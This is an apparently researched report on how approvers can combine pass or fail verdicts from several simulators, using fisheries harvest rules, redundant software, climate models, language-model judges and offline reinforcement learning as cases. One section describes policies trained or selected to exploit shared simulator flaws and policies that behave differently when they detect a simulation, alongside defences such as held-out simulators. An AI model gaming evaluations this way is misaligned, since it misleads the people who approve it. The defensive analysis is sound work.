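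Averaging costs instead of success rates would reveal the difference, but only if someone had assigned a cost to collisions. Rademeyer and colleagues note that combined statistics can hide low-plausibility tests in the tail of a distribution, where they get little attention. They want decision-makers to be told, before choosing, if a rule performs much worse in particular scenarios.

### Harvest rules tested in many models

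Management strategy evaluation, an established practice in fisheries science, closely resembles approving a policy on a panel of simulators. The policy is a harvest rule that turns survey data into a catch limit, and the simulators, called operating models, represent different theories of the fish stock.

The rule for Pacific sardines between 1998 and 2012 shows how simple such a policy can be. As Punt and colleagues describe it, the United States catch limit was

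(biomass − 150,000 tonnes) × fraction × 0.87,

up to a maximum of 200,000 tonnes. The fraction varied with sea temperature between 5 and 15 per cent, and 0.87 was the estimated share of the stock in American waters. With a biomass of a million tonnes and a fraction of 10 per cent, the limit would be about 74,000 tonnes.

To test a rule, scientists use an operating model to generate survey data with realistic errors. The rule calculates a catch limit from those data without using the true size of the simulated stock. The model then removes the catch, projects the stock forward in time and generates new data. This cycle usually continues for 10 to 20 simulated years for fish, and longer for whales. Scientists repeat the projection at least 100 times to account for chance. South Africa was the first to choose rules this way, for its anchovy fishery, and the method was later used for whales,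 tuna and lobsters.

The operating models normally fall into two groups. The reference set contains the most plausible and influential theories, and scientists choose a rule mainly on the basis of this set. The robustness set contains less plausible or less influential theories, which scientists use to check that the rule still behaves acceptably under unusual conditions. For South African hake, Rademeyer and colleagues describe a reference set of 24 models, which combined two assumptions about natural deaths, three about past catches and four about how many young fish the stock produces. The scientists first identified 28 robustness tests, then set aside those with results close to the reference set's.

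Leaving a model out gives it a weight of zero. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission's *Operating Models* describes a swordfish example in which only 110 of 2,592 combinations of assumptions passed a plausibility test. An approver who saw only those 110 would not know that the test had removed 96 per cent of the candidates.

Punt and colleagues note that decision-makers could, in principle, use a formula to choose a rule if they gave each model a probability and each outcome a numerical value. They knew of no rule in use that had been chosen this way. Decision-makers preferred to see how each candidate rule performed on each objective, such as catch size and risk to the stock.

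### Plausibility ranks for whales

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) uses ranks instead of numerical weights. Its scientists considered a scheme with four questions about how well a theory is supported by data on the same species and region, by data on a similar species or another region, by data on any species, and by general theory. According to Hill and colleagues, they did not use it, largely because they doubted the likelihood calculations that the first question required. They now discuss each assumption and rate its plausibility as high, medium or low, using medium if they cannot agree.

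A trial is one operating model with a particular set of assumptions. It takes the lowest rank among those assumptions, and the scientists ignore trials ranked low. This is simpler than multiplying probabilities but can give a different result. For example, if a trial has five independent assumptions, each ranked medium and each with a 50 per cent chance of being right, the trial also ranks as medium, although the chance that all five are right is only about 3 per cent.

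A whaling rule has to meet a higher standard in high-plausibility trials than in medium-plausibility ones. The IWC's *Report of the Sub-Committee on Implementation Reviews and Simulation Trials* (2020) sets out the test. The main measure is the whale population after 100 simulated years, as a share of what its habitat can support. The scientists take the fifth percentile, the level that the population falls below in only 5 per cent of runs, and compare it with results from a simpler one-stock trial under two settings of the commission's catch formula, labelled 0.72 and 0.60. A rule is acceptable if it beats the more demanding 0.72 benchmark, borderline if it beats only the 0.60 benchmark, and unacceptable if it beats neither. A rule can also qualify on a second measure, how far whaling reduces the population at its lowest point.

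For Bryde's whales in the western North Pacific, the IWC ran 20 trials, ten of high plausibility and ten of medium. The medium-plausibility trials assumed that the whales reproduce slowly and so can support little hunting. The scientists tested five rules under two plans for future surveys. All ten combinations were satisfactory in the high-plausibility trials and none was unacceptable in any trial, but only one was fully acceptable in all ten medium-plausibility trials.

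The guidelines allow a rule to pass if it is borderline, but close to acceptable, in a small number of medium trials. The scientists judged the borderline results to be only marginally below the standard and accepted all ten combinations. Two of these were borderline in six of the ten medium trials, which does not seem like a small number. The decision also affected catches. The median catch was 136 whales a year under the fully acceptable combination and 165 under one of the two with six borderline results.

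### Atlantic bluefin tuna

In a recent case, scientists working on bluefin tuna combined numerical weights with fixed thresholds. NOAA Fisheries, the United States fisheries agency, reported that the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted its first harvest rule for both Atlantic stocks in November 2022. The rule sets catch limits on both sides of the ocean.

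ICCAT's *Specifications for MSE Trials for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna* (2021) describes a reference set of 48 operating models, which combine three options for the number of young fish, two for the ages at which fish breed and die, four for the size of the population in the west and east, and two for how much to trust data on fish length. Experts ranked the plausibility of the options. The specifications also provide for a robustness set to help distinguish between rules. ICCAT's software documentation shows how scientists could tune candidate rules by calculating weighted medians and percentiles over the 48 models.

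ICCAT (2022) set two thresholds for each stock:

- at least a 60 per cent probability that the stock is neither overfished nor being overfished;
- at most a 15 per cent probability that it falls below a lower limit on its size.

Calculating a probability across several models requires a weight for each, even if the weights are equal. Pooling the models also allows good results in some to offset bad results in others. If all 48 had equal weight, seven could give a 100 per cent probability that a stock would fall below the limit, and the pooled probability could still be as low as 14.6 per cent. Requiring a probability of at most 15 per cent in every model would prevent this, but a bad result in the least plausible model would again be enough to reject a policy.

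ICCAT has continued with the approach and lists a rule for North Atlantic swordfish adopted in 2024. Adoption shows that many countries can agree on a procedure of this kind, but not whether the rule protects the tuna better than another choice of weights would have, because only the outcome under the adopted rule can be observed.

### Weights estimated from few outcomes

Weights that are best in theory can do worse than equal weights if the approver has to estimate them from a few real outcomes. Suppose A, B and C in fact all have the original error rates, and the approver tests each on ten unacceptable policies. Each simulator has a 35 per cent chance of wrongly passing none of them, so there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one looks perfect. If the approver sets that simulator's wrong-pass rate to zero, its passes count as infinitely strong evidence, and the approver will approve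 every policy it passes, whatever the other two return. The false approval rate is then at least 10 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for a simple majority.

Economic forecasters have met the same problem when they average numerical predictions. If the forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each forecast's errors. For example, if three simulators predict success rates with typical errors (standard deviations) of 5, 10 and 10 percentage points, the best weights are in the ratio 4:1:1. The weighted average then has a typical error of 4.1 points, compared with 5.0 for equal weights. But if these weights were estimated from a small sample and all three simulators actually have typical errors of 10 points, the weighted average has a typical error of 7.1 points, compared with 5.8 for equal weights.

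Simple averages of economic forecasts have often matched or beaten averages with estimated weights. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. A leading explanation is that errors in estimating the weights can reduce accuracy by more than the optimal weights would improve it.

One remedy is to move the estimates towards each other by adding one imaginary wrong pass and one imaginary correct fail to each simulator's record. A simulator with no wrong passes in ten trials then has an estimated rate of 1 in 12, or 8 per cent, and no longer decides the outcome alone. The imaginary results matter less as the number of real trials grows.

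Panels that combine verdicts are also less sensitive to weights than one might expect from the formulas, because three simulators can return only eight sets of verdicts. With the improved simulator A and a loss ratio of 10, "A and at least one other" remains the best rule whenever A's wrong-pass rate is between 0.3 and 13 per cent, if the other error rates stay the same. The approver needs to know only that A's rate is in that range.

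### Accuracy on new kinds of policy

A simulator's record covers only the policies it was tested on. In an example from Hill and colleagues, a straight line relates the number of young fish joining a stock to sea temperature, but it predicts fewer than zero fish below 2°C. A weight based on warmer years would not reflect this error. Simulators face the same risk outside their tested range, since versions of the race-car model disagreed more as the car cornered harder.

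The harm from misplaced trust depends on the rule. At a loss ratio of 10, A has a veto, so its mistakes mainly cause false rejections. If A wrongly fails 40 per cent of acceptable policies of a new kind, the weighted rule rejects 41 per cent of them, compared with 12 per cent under a majority. At a loss ratio of 1, a pass from A is enough for approval even if B and C both fail the policy. If A wrongly passes 30 per cent of unacceptable policies of the new kind, the weighted rule approves 31 per cent of them, compared with 6 per cent under a majority.

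An approver can limit this by keeping separate records for different conditions, such as dry and wet roads, and by returning to equal weights where a simulator has no record. Separate records are more relevant, but each contains fewer outcomes, which makes the weights harder to estimate.

### Disputes over weights

People who want a particular decision have a reason to argue for weights that produce it. Suppose that B and C pass a policy and the improved A fails it. The product is 3.7, so at a loss ratio of 10 the approver rejects the policy. If the policy's developer can persuade the approver that A wrongly fails 15 per cent of acceptable policies rather than 5 per cent, the product rises to 11 and the approver accepts the policy. A test on 20 acceptable policies might not settle the argument, because a simulator with a true rate of 15 per cent has an 18 per cent chance of wrongly failing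 at most one of them, and a simulator with a rate of 5 per cent wrongly fails one on average.

Pastene and Hatanaka describe a real dispute of this kind in *A brief background of the RMP Implementations for western North Pacific common*. The International Whaling Commission's scientific committee tried for ten years, until 2003, to settle on a rule for minke whales. It had four theories of how the whales divide into separate stocks. Japanese scientists presented a statistical comparison that gave two of the theories low plausibility, but the committee did not agree that the method was valid. To finish the work, it ranked all four as having high plausibility.

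This made the result resemble a worst-case rule. Only two of six candidate rules were acceptable under all four theories. Under the two theories that the Japanese scientists favoured, all six were acceptable and a different rule performed best on catches. Most committee members recommended one of the two rules that passed under every theory, and others recommended the one with better catches. Under one of the disputed theories, the majority's choice would have directed most of the catch offshore, out of reach of small coastal whalers. Pastene and Hatanaka worked at a Japanese whaling research institute, so they were party to the dispute. They add that the two disputed theories were later abandoned. If that is correct, a high rank reflected a failure to agree more than the strength of the evidence.

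Fixing the weights before anyone sees the results makes it harder to choose them for their effect. The IWC sets its pass standards for each rank in advance, which Punt and colleagues say makes the choice of a rule almost automatic. The IOTC guide similarly recommends agreeing beforehand on which risks are unacceptable. *A Preliminary Roadmap for MSE Development* (Carruthers, 2024) sets deadlines after which new data can no longer alter the models. Yet it also allows scientists to reweight the models by their credibility and influence on the results after seeing how candidate rules perform in them. Reweighting has a practical purpose, because a large set may contain many models that test a rule in nearly the same way. But someone who knows which rules do well in each model can also choose weights that help a preferred rule.

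Punt and colleagues expect ranks to be easier to agree on than exact numbers. An approver can also publish what the decision would be under several sets of weights. If every reasonable set leads to approval, the parties need not agree on one. If the decision changes, the approver at least knows which assumption it depends on.

Some fisheries bodies show managers the results under extreme but plausible assumptions instead of weighting the models. Hill and colleagues describe this approach in the Antarctic krill fishery, where scientists used two ecosystem models to compare six ways of dividing up the catch. Hill and colleagues consider the approach better suited to eliminating poor options than to choosing among good ones. An approver who has only one policy to judge may mostly need to know whether it is a poor one.

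Weights can only shift influence among the models on the panel. Punt and colleagues report that scientists developing a harvest rule for southern bluefin tuna did not at first consider that past catches might have been larger than recorded. This turned out to be a key uncertainty, and reweighting models that all accepted the recorded catches could not have accounted for it.

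## Errors that the simulators share

The simulators on a panel can share an error, just as the tuna models could because they all relied on the same catch records. Most of the error rates calculated so far assume that errors are independent.

Suppose that for 30 per cent of policies, A, B and C return one common verdict, which is wrong as often as a single simulator's verdict would be. For the other 70 per cent, they err independently. Then

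P(all three pass | policy unacceptable) = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.001 ≈ 0.031,

P(at least two pass | policy unacceptable) = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.028 ≈ 0.050.

Each simulator still wrongly passes 10 per cent of unacceptable policies and wrongly fails 15 per cent of acceptable ones, so checking the simulators one at a time would not reveal the change.

| Rule | False approvals, independent errors | False approvals, common verdict | False rejections, independent errors | False rejections, common verdict |
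|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three pass | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| All three pass | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.386 | 0.315 |

The worst-case rule's false approval rate rises about thirtyfold, while that of a majority vote less than doubles. The worst-case rule still approves fewer unacceptable policies than a majority vote, but its advantage is much smaller. Enlarging the panel barely helps, because the common verdict approves 3 per cent of unacceptable policies whatever the panel's size. Going from three simulators to ten lowers the worst-case rule's false approval rate only from 0.031 to 0.030, while its false rejection rate rises from 0.315 to 0.607.

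A unanimous pass is also less reassuring when simulators share errors. If one submitted policy in ten is unacceptable, about 1 in 5,500 unanimously passed policies is unacceptable when errors are independent, compared with about 1 in 200 with the common verdict.

An approver who uses a weighted rule can no longer multiply likelihood ratios. Three independent passes would give a ratio of 8.5³, or 614, but here the ratio is

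(0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.614) / 0.031 ≈ 22.

Two passes and a fail still give a ratio of 12, because the simulators can only disagree when they err independently. Adding simulators beyond the third weakens the evidence from a unanimous pass, and with ten the ratio is 13. Ten independent simulators would all pass an acceptable policy only 20 per cent of the time, so when all ten pass a policy, they are more likely to be sharing one verdict than reaching it independently.

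### Hard cases are hard for everyone

Teams that never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this happens in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. Some inputs are harder than others, and each team is more likely to make mistakes on the hard ones.

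The argument carries over to simulators. For an unacceptable policy π, let θ(π) be the share of all the simulators teams might build that would wrongly pass it. Two separately built simulators both wrongly pass π with probability θ(π)². Averaged over unacceptable policies,

P(both wrongly pass) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value for independent errors. The second term, the variance of θ, is zero only if the simulators are as likely to pass one unacceptable policy as any other.

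Suppose that θ is 0.05 for nine in ten unacceptable policies and 0.55 for the rest, which are the hard ones. One simulator still wrongly passes 10 per cent of unacceptable policies on average. All three wrongly pass 1.7 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if their errors were independent, and at least two wrongly pass 6.4 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent. This happens even though the teams share no code or data. As with the wet-road policies earlier, a majority vote does worse on the hard policies as the panel grows. With a very large panel, its overall false approval rate would be back at 10 per cent.

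Eckhardt and Lee give an invented example in which the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas the formula for independent errors predicts a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. To get below one failure in a billion, the user would need 17 programs instead of the five that would be enough if errors were independent.

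Teams that use different methods may find different cases hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's analysis and finds that diverse methods make joint failure less likely. In the example above, two simulators built by the same method both wrongly pass 3.3 per cent of unacceptable policies. If the second simulator is instead built by a method that has equally many hard policies but none in common with the first, both wrongly pass 0.75 per cent, less than the 1 per cent for independent errors.

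### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all of them ran on the same million random inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates from the programs' individual failure rates that, if failures were independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, but this happened on 1,255.

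In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five AI systems that write software, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on the million inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with 115 such inputs expected if the programs had failed independently.

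Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they measured the circle passing through all three points, even though a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Using different AI systems gave limited protection against shared errors. Among pairs of failing programs from different systems, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same system.

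Majority voting still reduced failures. The average fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and 68 per cent of groups never failed. The worst program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. But the groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, so voting removed the unusual mistakes and had almost no effect on the common one.

A few failures came from ambiguous wording about angles in the specification that all the programmers received. A panel's written test description can cause shared errors in the same way. According to Shape of Code, there is no known published study that separates the specification's effect from other causes. Each experiment also used only one small program, so the results are better evidence that separate authors make the same mistakes than of how often simulator teams make them.

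### Family trees of climate models

Kuma et al. (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, grouped climate models by the origins of their code and identified 12 main families. Their family tree covers 167 models, according to the science magazine Eos, and 114 of these took part in three rounds of an international comparison project. Models in the same family often respond similarly to greenhouse gases. PCIC's *Climate model genealogy and its relationship to modelled climate properties* (2024) adds that models with shared code therefore tend to project similar temperatures.

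Some of these relationships can be seen without access to the code. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped climate models by their simulated temperature and rainfall patterns. Models from the same institution were strongly similar, as were models from different institutions that used versions of the same atmospheric component.

An average that gives every model equal weight counts a family of related models once for each member. Kuma et al. propose weighting by family or by shared code instead. Suppose three of five simulators use the same physics engine and pass a policy, while the other two have unrelated engines and fail it. The policy wins three to two if each simulator has one vote, but loses two to one if each family has one vote.

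Giving related climate models less weight can discard good information, since two related models may agree because both are right. The family trees show that models resemble each other, but not that they share an error. Nobody can yet check the models' end-of-century projections against the outcome.

### Language models as judges and users

Besides judging generated videos, language models can simulate the customers when the policy under test is a conversational agent. Either use can make otherwise unrelated simulators err together.

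Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent, but this baseline is low because some wrong options are more tempting. Models from the same developer agreed more often when wrong. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different developers.

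In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected of independent judges with the same accuracy. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Weighting the models by accuracy or with a more elaborate statistical method closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

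Kohli also sorted the items by how much people disagreed about them, but this explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the gap on the main dataset. That doesn't refute Eckhardt and Lee, because the items people find hard may not be the ones language models find hard.

More accurate judges can be more likely to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from different companies that were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Correlations between leading models were about the same across companies (0.42) as within one (0.40), but only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller open one. Even so, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for a mixed panel of 11. Adding weak simulators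 for the sake of independence can therefore make decisions worse.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models simulating customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models were more uniform and cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. An agent that handles vague or annoyed customers badly could therefore do well with all 31 models.

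The bias can also work against the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made agents look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were also less accurate substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English. Changing the model that simulated the customer altered the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Agreement between two such models, however, would not show that either behaved like real customers.

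### Optimism about unfamiliar policies

World models may share a different bias. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested an early version of WorldGym, a world model trained partly on runs by a policy called OpenVLA. They added random noise to OpenVLA's actions to create unfamiliar policies, and compared WorldGym's results with those from LIBERO, a conventional simulator. The first row below averages the figures for four groups of tasks.

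| Policy | Success in LIBERO (%) | Success in the world model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 67 | 42 |
| OpenVLA with light noise | 9 | 50 |
| OpenVLA with moderate noise | 6 | 28 |
| OpenVLA with heavy noise | 0 | 12 |

The world model underestimated the familiar policy, OpenVLA, and overestimated the unfamiliar ones. It ranked the three noisy versions in the right order, but the evidence for that order is weak because their scores have standard errors of about 15 points. It also scored OpenVLA slightly lower than the lightly noisy version, although OpenVLA succeeded seven times as often in LIBERO.

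Quevedo and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the videos. In a separate check on recordings from LIBERO and real robots, GPT-4o rarely mistook a failure for a success, so the optimism probably came from the generated videos.

If every learned simulator on a panel overestimated success rates in this way, no rule for combining their verdicts could correct the error. If approval required a 25 per cent success rate, they could all pass a policy that actually succeeds 6 per cent of the time. A developer could still use the panel to choose among several unfamiliar policies, if the errors didn't change how the policies ranked.

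Adding a hand-built simulator to the panel would help if its errors had different causes from those of the other simulators. For example, hand-built simulators have trouble with soft objects, whose behaviour a world model can learn from video. On tasks with soft objects, though, the hand-built simulator might be no more reliable than the others.

### Errors that the policy creates

A developer with access to the panel can train a policy against it, keeping whatever changes raise its scores. Some changes improve the policy, while others only exploit a simulator's mistakes, such as too much tyre grip in a bend. If the policy has to pass in all three simulators, training will favour changes that exploit mistakes all three share. The lane-keeping studies carry some of this risk because they tested their models in simulators that had already been used in training.

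Selection can have the same effect without further training. Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of an unacceptable policy and submits one that passes in every simulator, if there is one. If the versions pass or fail independently of each other, the chance of finding one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10 with independent simulators,

1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96 with the common verdict.

Similar versions tend to pass or fail together, so the real chances would be lower. But the approver would see only one policy with three passes, and would not know how many versions the developer had discarded.

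A policy may also behave differently in tests because it responds to features that many simulators share, such as unusually clean images or standard starting positions. This requires no intention to deceive, because training can link behaviour to any feature of the input. Suppose a policy fails in 2 per cent of tests with these features and 30 per cent of real situations. The simulators would then agree on a failure rate of about 2 per cent, even if their physics were perfect.

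Building the simulators more independently does not solve the problem of a policy that acts differently when it detects a simulation. An approver can compare the policy's actions in simulated scenes with its actions on recordings of similar real scenes. A large difference would be a warning, but a match would not rule out the problem, since the policy might also distinguish recordings from live use.

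### Measuring dependence

The most direct measure of shared error is the co-failure rate, the share of policies with known outcomes that two or more simulators misclassify. An approver should calculate it separately for acceptable and unacceptable policies, because wrongly failing a policy and wrongly passing one have different consequences. Of 200 unacceptable policies, simulators A and B should both wrongly pass about two if their errors are independent and about seven under the common-verdict model.

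Smaller samples are much less informative. With 30 unacceptable policies, there is a 32 per cent chance of seeing no joint wrong pass by A and B even under the common-verdict model. For three simulators, it takes about 3,000 unacceptable policies with no joint wrong pass to show with 95 per cent confidence that the joint rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly argues that, for software that must almost never fail, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

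Policies already in use are also a biased sample. Under the worst-case rule, each of them passed in every simulator, so if one proves unacceptable, every simulator was wrong about it. Audits of unanimous approvals can find these shared errors, but they cannot show how often one simulator errs alone.

A common summary is the effective number of simulators,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two simulators. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the simulators always err together. In the common-verdict model ρ is 0.3, so three simulators are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of them can be worth more than 3.3.

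By this measure, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and the ten judges on Hossain and colleagues' main panel to 3.5. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, estimated that its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt. The panel still outperformed every individual judge.

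Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. An average correlation does not show whether each mistake is shared by the whole panel or only by part of it. Under the common-verdict model with a correlation of 0.3, any two simulators both wrongly pass 3.7 per cent of unacceptable policies. If these are the same policies for every pair, the worst-case rule and a majority vote both falsely approve 3.7 per cent. With the same correlation, A and B might instead share errors through a physics engine, B and C through training data, and A and C through a video judge. If no error is common to all three, the worst-case rule falsely approves none and a majority vote falsely approves 11.1 per cent.

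### Held-out simulators and disclosure

An approver can guard against policies being trained or selected to exploit simulator flaws by holding back a simulator, D, that developers never see. A policy that exploits a flaw in A, B and C will gain nothing from it in D unless D has the same flaw. But keeping D secret does not by itself prevent it from sharing the others' flaws. If the common verdict extended to D, then D would wrongly pass 98 per cent of the unacceptable policies that A, B and C had unanimously passed, compared with 10 per cent if its errors were independent.

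Repeated use also weakens the protection. If D wrongly passes 10 per cent of unacceptable policies at random, a developer who can submit 20 such policies has an 88 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The approver therefore needs to limit the number of attempts, or replace D from time to time.

Disclosing shared components can help the approver choose a held-out simulator that differs from the rest. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish six test components, from the road to the computer running the driving software, and these could serve as a checklist. For each one, a team would name the software, the data and any base model behind it. The list should also cover the success criterion and the judge.

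Such a list would miss beliefs that teams share, like the same wrong estimate of tyre grip. It would also miss relationships that the teams do not know about or report. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

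## Using disagreement to trigger further investigation

Most of the rules described so far turn a split panel into an approval or a rejection. An approver can instead treat the split as a reason to find out more, as drug regulators do when two predictions about an impurity conflict. The simplest rule with this third outcome is

approve if every simulator passes the policy,

reject if every simulator fails it,

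investigate otherwise.

In the running example with independent errors, the rule sends 38 per cent of acceptable policies and 27 per cent of unacceptable ones to investigation. The table applies the rule to 1,000 policies, 200 of them unacceptable.

| Panel's verdicts | Acceptable policies | Unacceptable policies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes | 491 | 0.2 | approve |
| Two passes, one fail | 260 | 5.4 | investigate |
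| One pass, two fails | 46 | 49 | investigate |
| Three fails | 2.7 | 146 | reject |

The unanimous verdicts produce 0.2 false approvals and 2.7 false rejections, compared with 5.6 and 49 under a majority vote, but the approver has to carry out 360 investigations. If those investigations reach the wrong answer for 5 per cent of the policies that should be approved and 5 per cent of those that should be rejected, the totals rise to 2.9 false approvals and 18 false rejections.

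### When an investigation is worth its cost

The engineer C. K. Chow developed the theory of this third outcome in 1957 and 1970 for machines that read printed characters. A machine could either name a character or leave it to a person, which Chow called "rejection". The equivalent here is to investigate further. Under Chow's rule, the machine declines to answer when its most probable answer is too uncertain, given how harmful an error would be compared with declining.

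For approvals, let q be the probability that the policy is unacceptable given the panel's verdicts, with c_1 and c_2 again the costs of a false approval and a false rejection. Suppose an investigation costs d and always finds the truth. The expected costs are

approve: q × c_1,

reject: (1 − q) × c_2,

investigate: d.

Investigating has the lowest expected loss when d/c_1 < q < 1 − d/c_2. The value of information is the expected loss that the investigation removes, so for a perfect investigation it equals the expected loss of the best decision without investigating. In the next table, a false approval is again 40 times as bad as a false rejection, and losses are in units of one false rejection.

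| Panel's verdicts | Probability unacceptable | Best immediate decision | Expected cost of that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes | 0.04% | approve | 0.016 |
| Two passes, one fail | 2.0% | approve | 0.81 |
| One pass, two fails | 51% | reject | 0.49 |
| Three fails | 98% | reject | 0.018 |

The simple rule is therefore best if an investigation costs between 0.018 and 0.49 times as much as a false rejection. If a false rejection costs £100,000, that range is £1,800 to £49,000. If an investigation costs between £49,000 and £81,000, the approver should investigate only policies with two passes and reject those with one. Policies with two passes take priority, even though 98 per cent of them are acceptable, because approving an unacceptable one is so costly.

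An imperfect investigation is worth less than a perfect one, and it is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. Suppose a policy passed in one simulator and the investigation is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the investigation clears the policy, the probability that the policy is unacceptable falls from 51 to about 5 per cent. At these costs, the approver needs that probability to be below 2.4 per cent, so the approver would reject the policy whatever the investigation found, and the money spent on it would be wasted.

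### Choosing a trigger

A split vote is easy to detect but depends heavily on where the criterion lies. With a criterion of 65 per cent, success rates of 64, 66 and 66 per cent produce a split vote although the simulators nearly agree. If the rates are 66, 80 and 99 per cent, the policy passes in all three simulators despite a 33-point spread.

The approver could instead investigate when the criterion lies between the lowest and highest scores or within a few points of either. This is a better trigger than a limit on the spread, max(s_i) − min(s_i), which would catch the 33-point difference but also rates of 78, 90 and 99, where even the lowest score clears the criterion comfortably. The criterion-based trigger would still send the near-agreement of 64, 66 and 66 to investigation, but repeated runs may settle such a case with little extra work.

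When an approver is choosing between two policies, a reversal of ranking matters more than a split vote. In the earlier example, A and B gave opposite verdicts on policies X and Y but agreed that X was better, so their disagreement would not affect the choice. C's ranking would affect it, because C put Y first. But simulators will often rank two equally good policies differently by chance. To avoid investigating these reversals, the approver can require that each simulator predict a difference of, say, at least five points.

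A severe forecast from one simulator, such as a collision with a pedestrian, can justify an investigation even when the average score is high. This rule need not cause many unnecessary investigations. If each of three simulators independently makes a false severe forecast for 2 per cent of sound policies, about 6 per cent of sound policies will be investigated. Severity can also show which disagreements need less attention. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues studied breast X-rays on which two readers disagreed about a low-suspicion abnormality. They found that letting a third reader settle these cases would reduce the number of women called back without lowering the number of cancers found.

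### Stopping a simulation where models disagree

All of these triggers use the results of completed runs, but a check at every step can also show where in a run the disagreement begins. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) used such a check to train policies from a fixed set of recordings, without further access to the real environment. A policy trained in a learned model tends to drift into situations that the recordings do not cover, where the model may wrongly predict high rewards.

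MOReL trains four neural networks on the same recordings, with different starting weights and the data in a different order. Each network predicts the next state from the current state s and action a. The method then calculates

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖,

the largest distance between any two predictions. If this exceeds a threshold, the simulated run moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and collects a large penalty. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations in which the models disagree.

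Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's score in this pessimistic model cannot exceed its real score by more than a limited amount. If the starting states are known exactly,

pessimistic score ≤ real score + 2γR × α / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount on later rewards and α limits the model's error in the situations it treats as known. The allowance can be very large for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, total scores lie between −100 and 100, and an α of just 1 per cent gives an allowance of 198. To reduce the allowance to 10, α would have to be about 0.05 per cent.

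The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On simulated walking and running tasks, the pessimistic score never substantially exceeded the score in the physics simulator that stood in for reality. Without the halting rule, performance sometimes fell sharply after a few hundred rounds of training. MOReL had the best average result in 12 of 20 combinations of task and data set, compared with five for the next best method. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method of its kind, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated runs in a similar way.

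The theorem requires a guarantee that the model is accurate wherever the run continues. In practice, MOReL instead relies on agreement among four networks, which can all be wrong in the same way because they learned from the same recordings. When a run halts, MOReL only gives the policy a low score, whereas an approver could use the state and action at which the run stopped as the starting point for a real trial.

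### From repeated runs to real trials

A sensible investigation usually starts with the cheapest checks and stops once the disagreement has an explanation that settles the decision:

1. Repeat the runs in each simulator, to see whether chance produced the split.
2. Align the inputs and the definition of failure.
3. Find the first step at which the simulated histories part.
4. Run the disputed scenarios in a more detailed simulator.
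5. Run a limited number of real trials.

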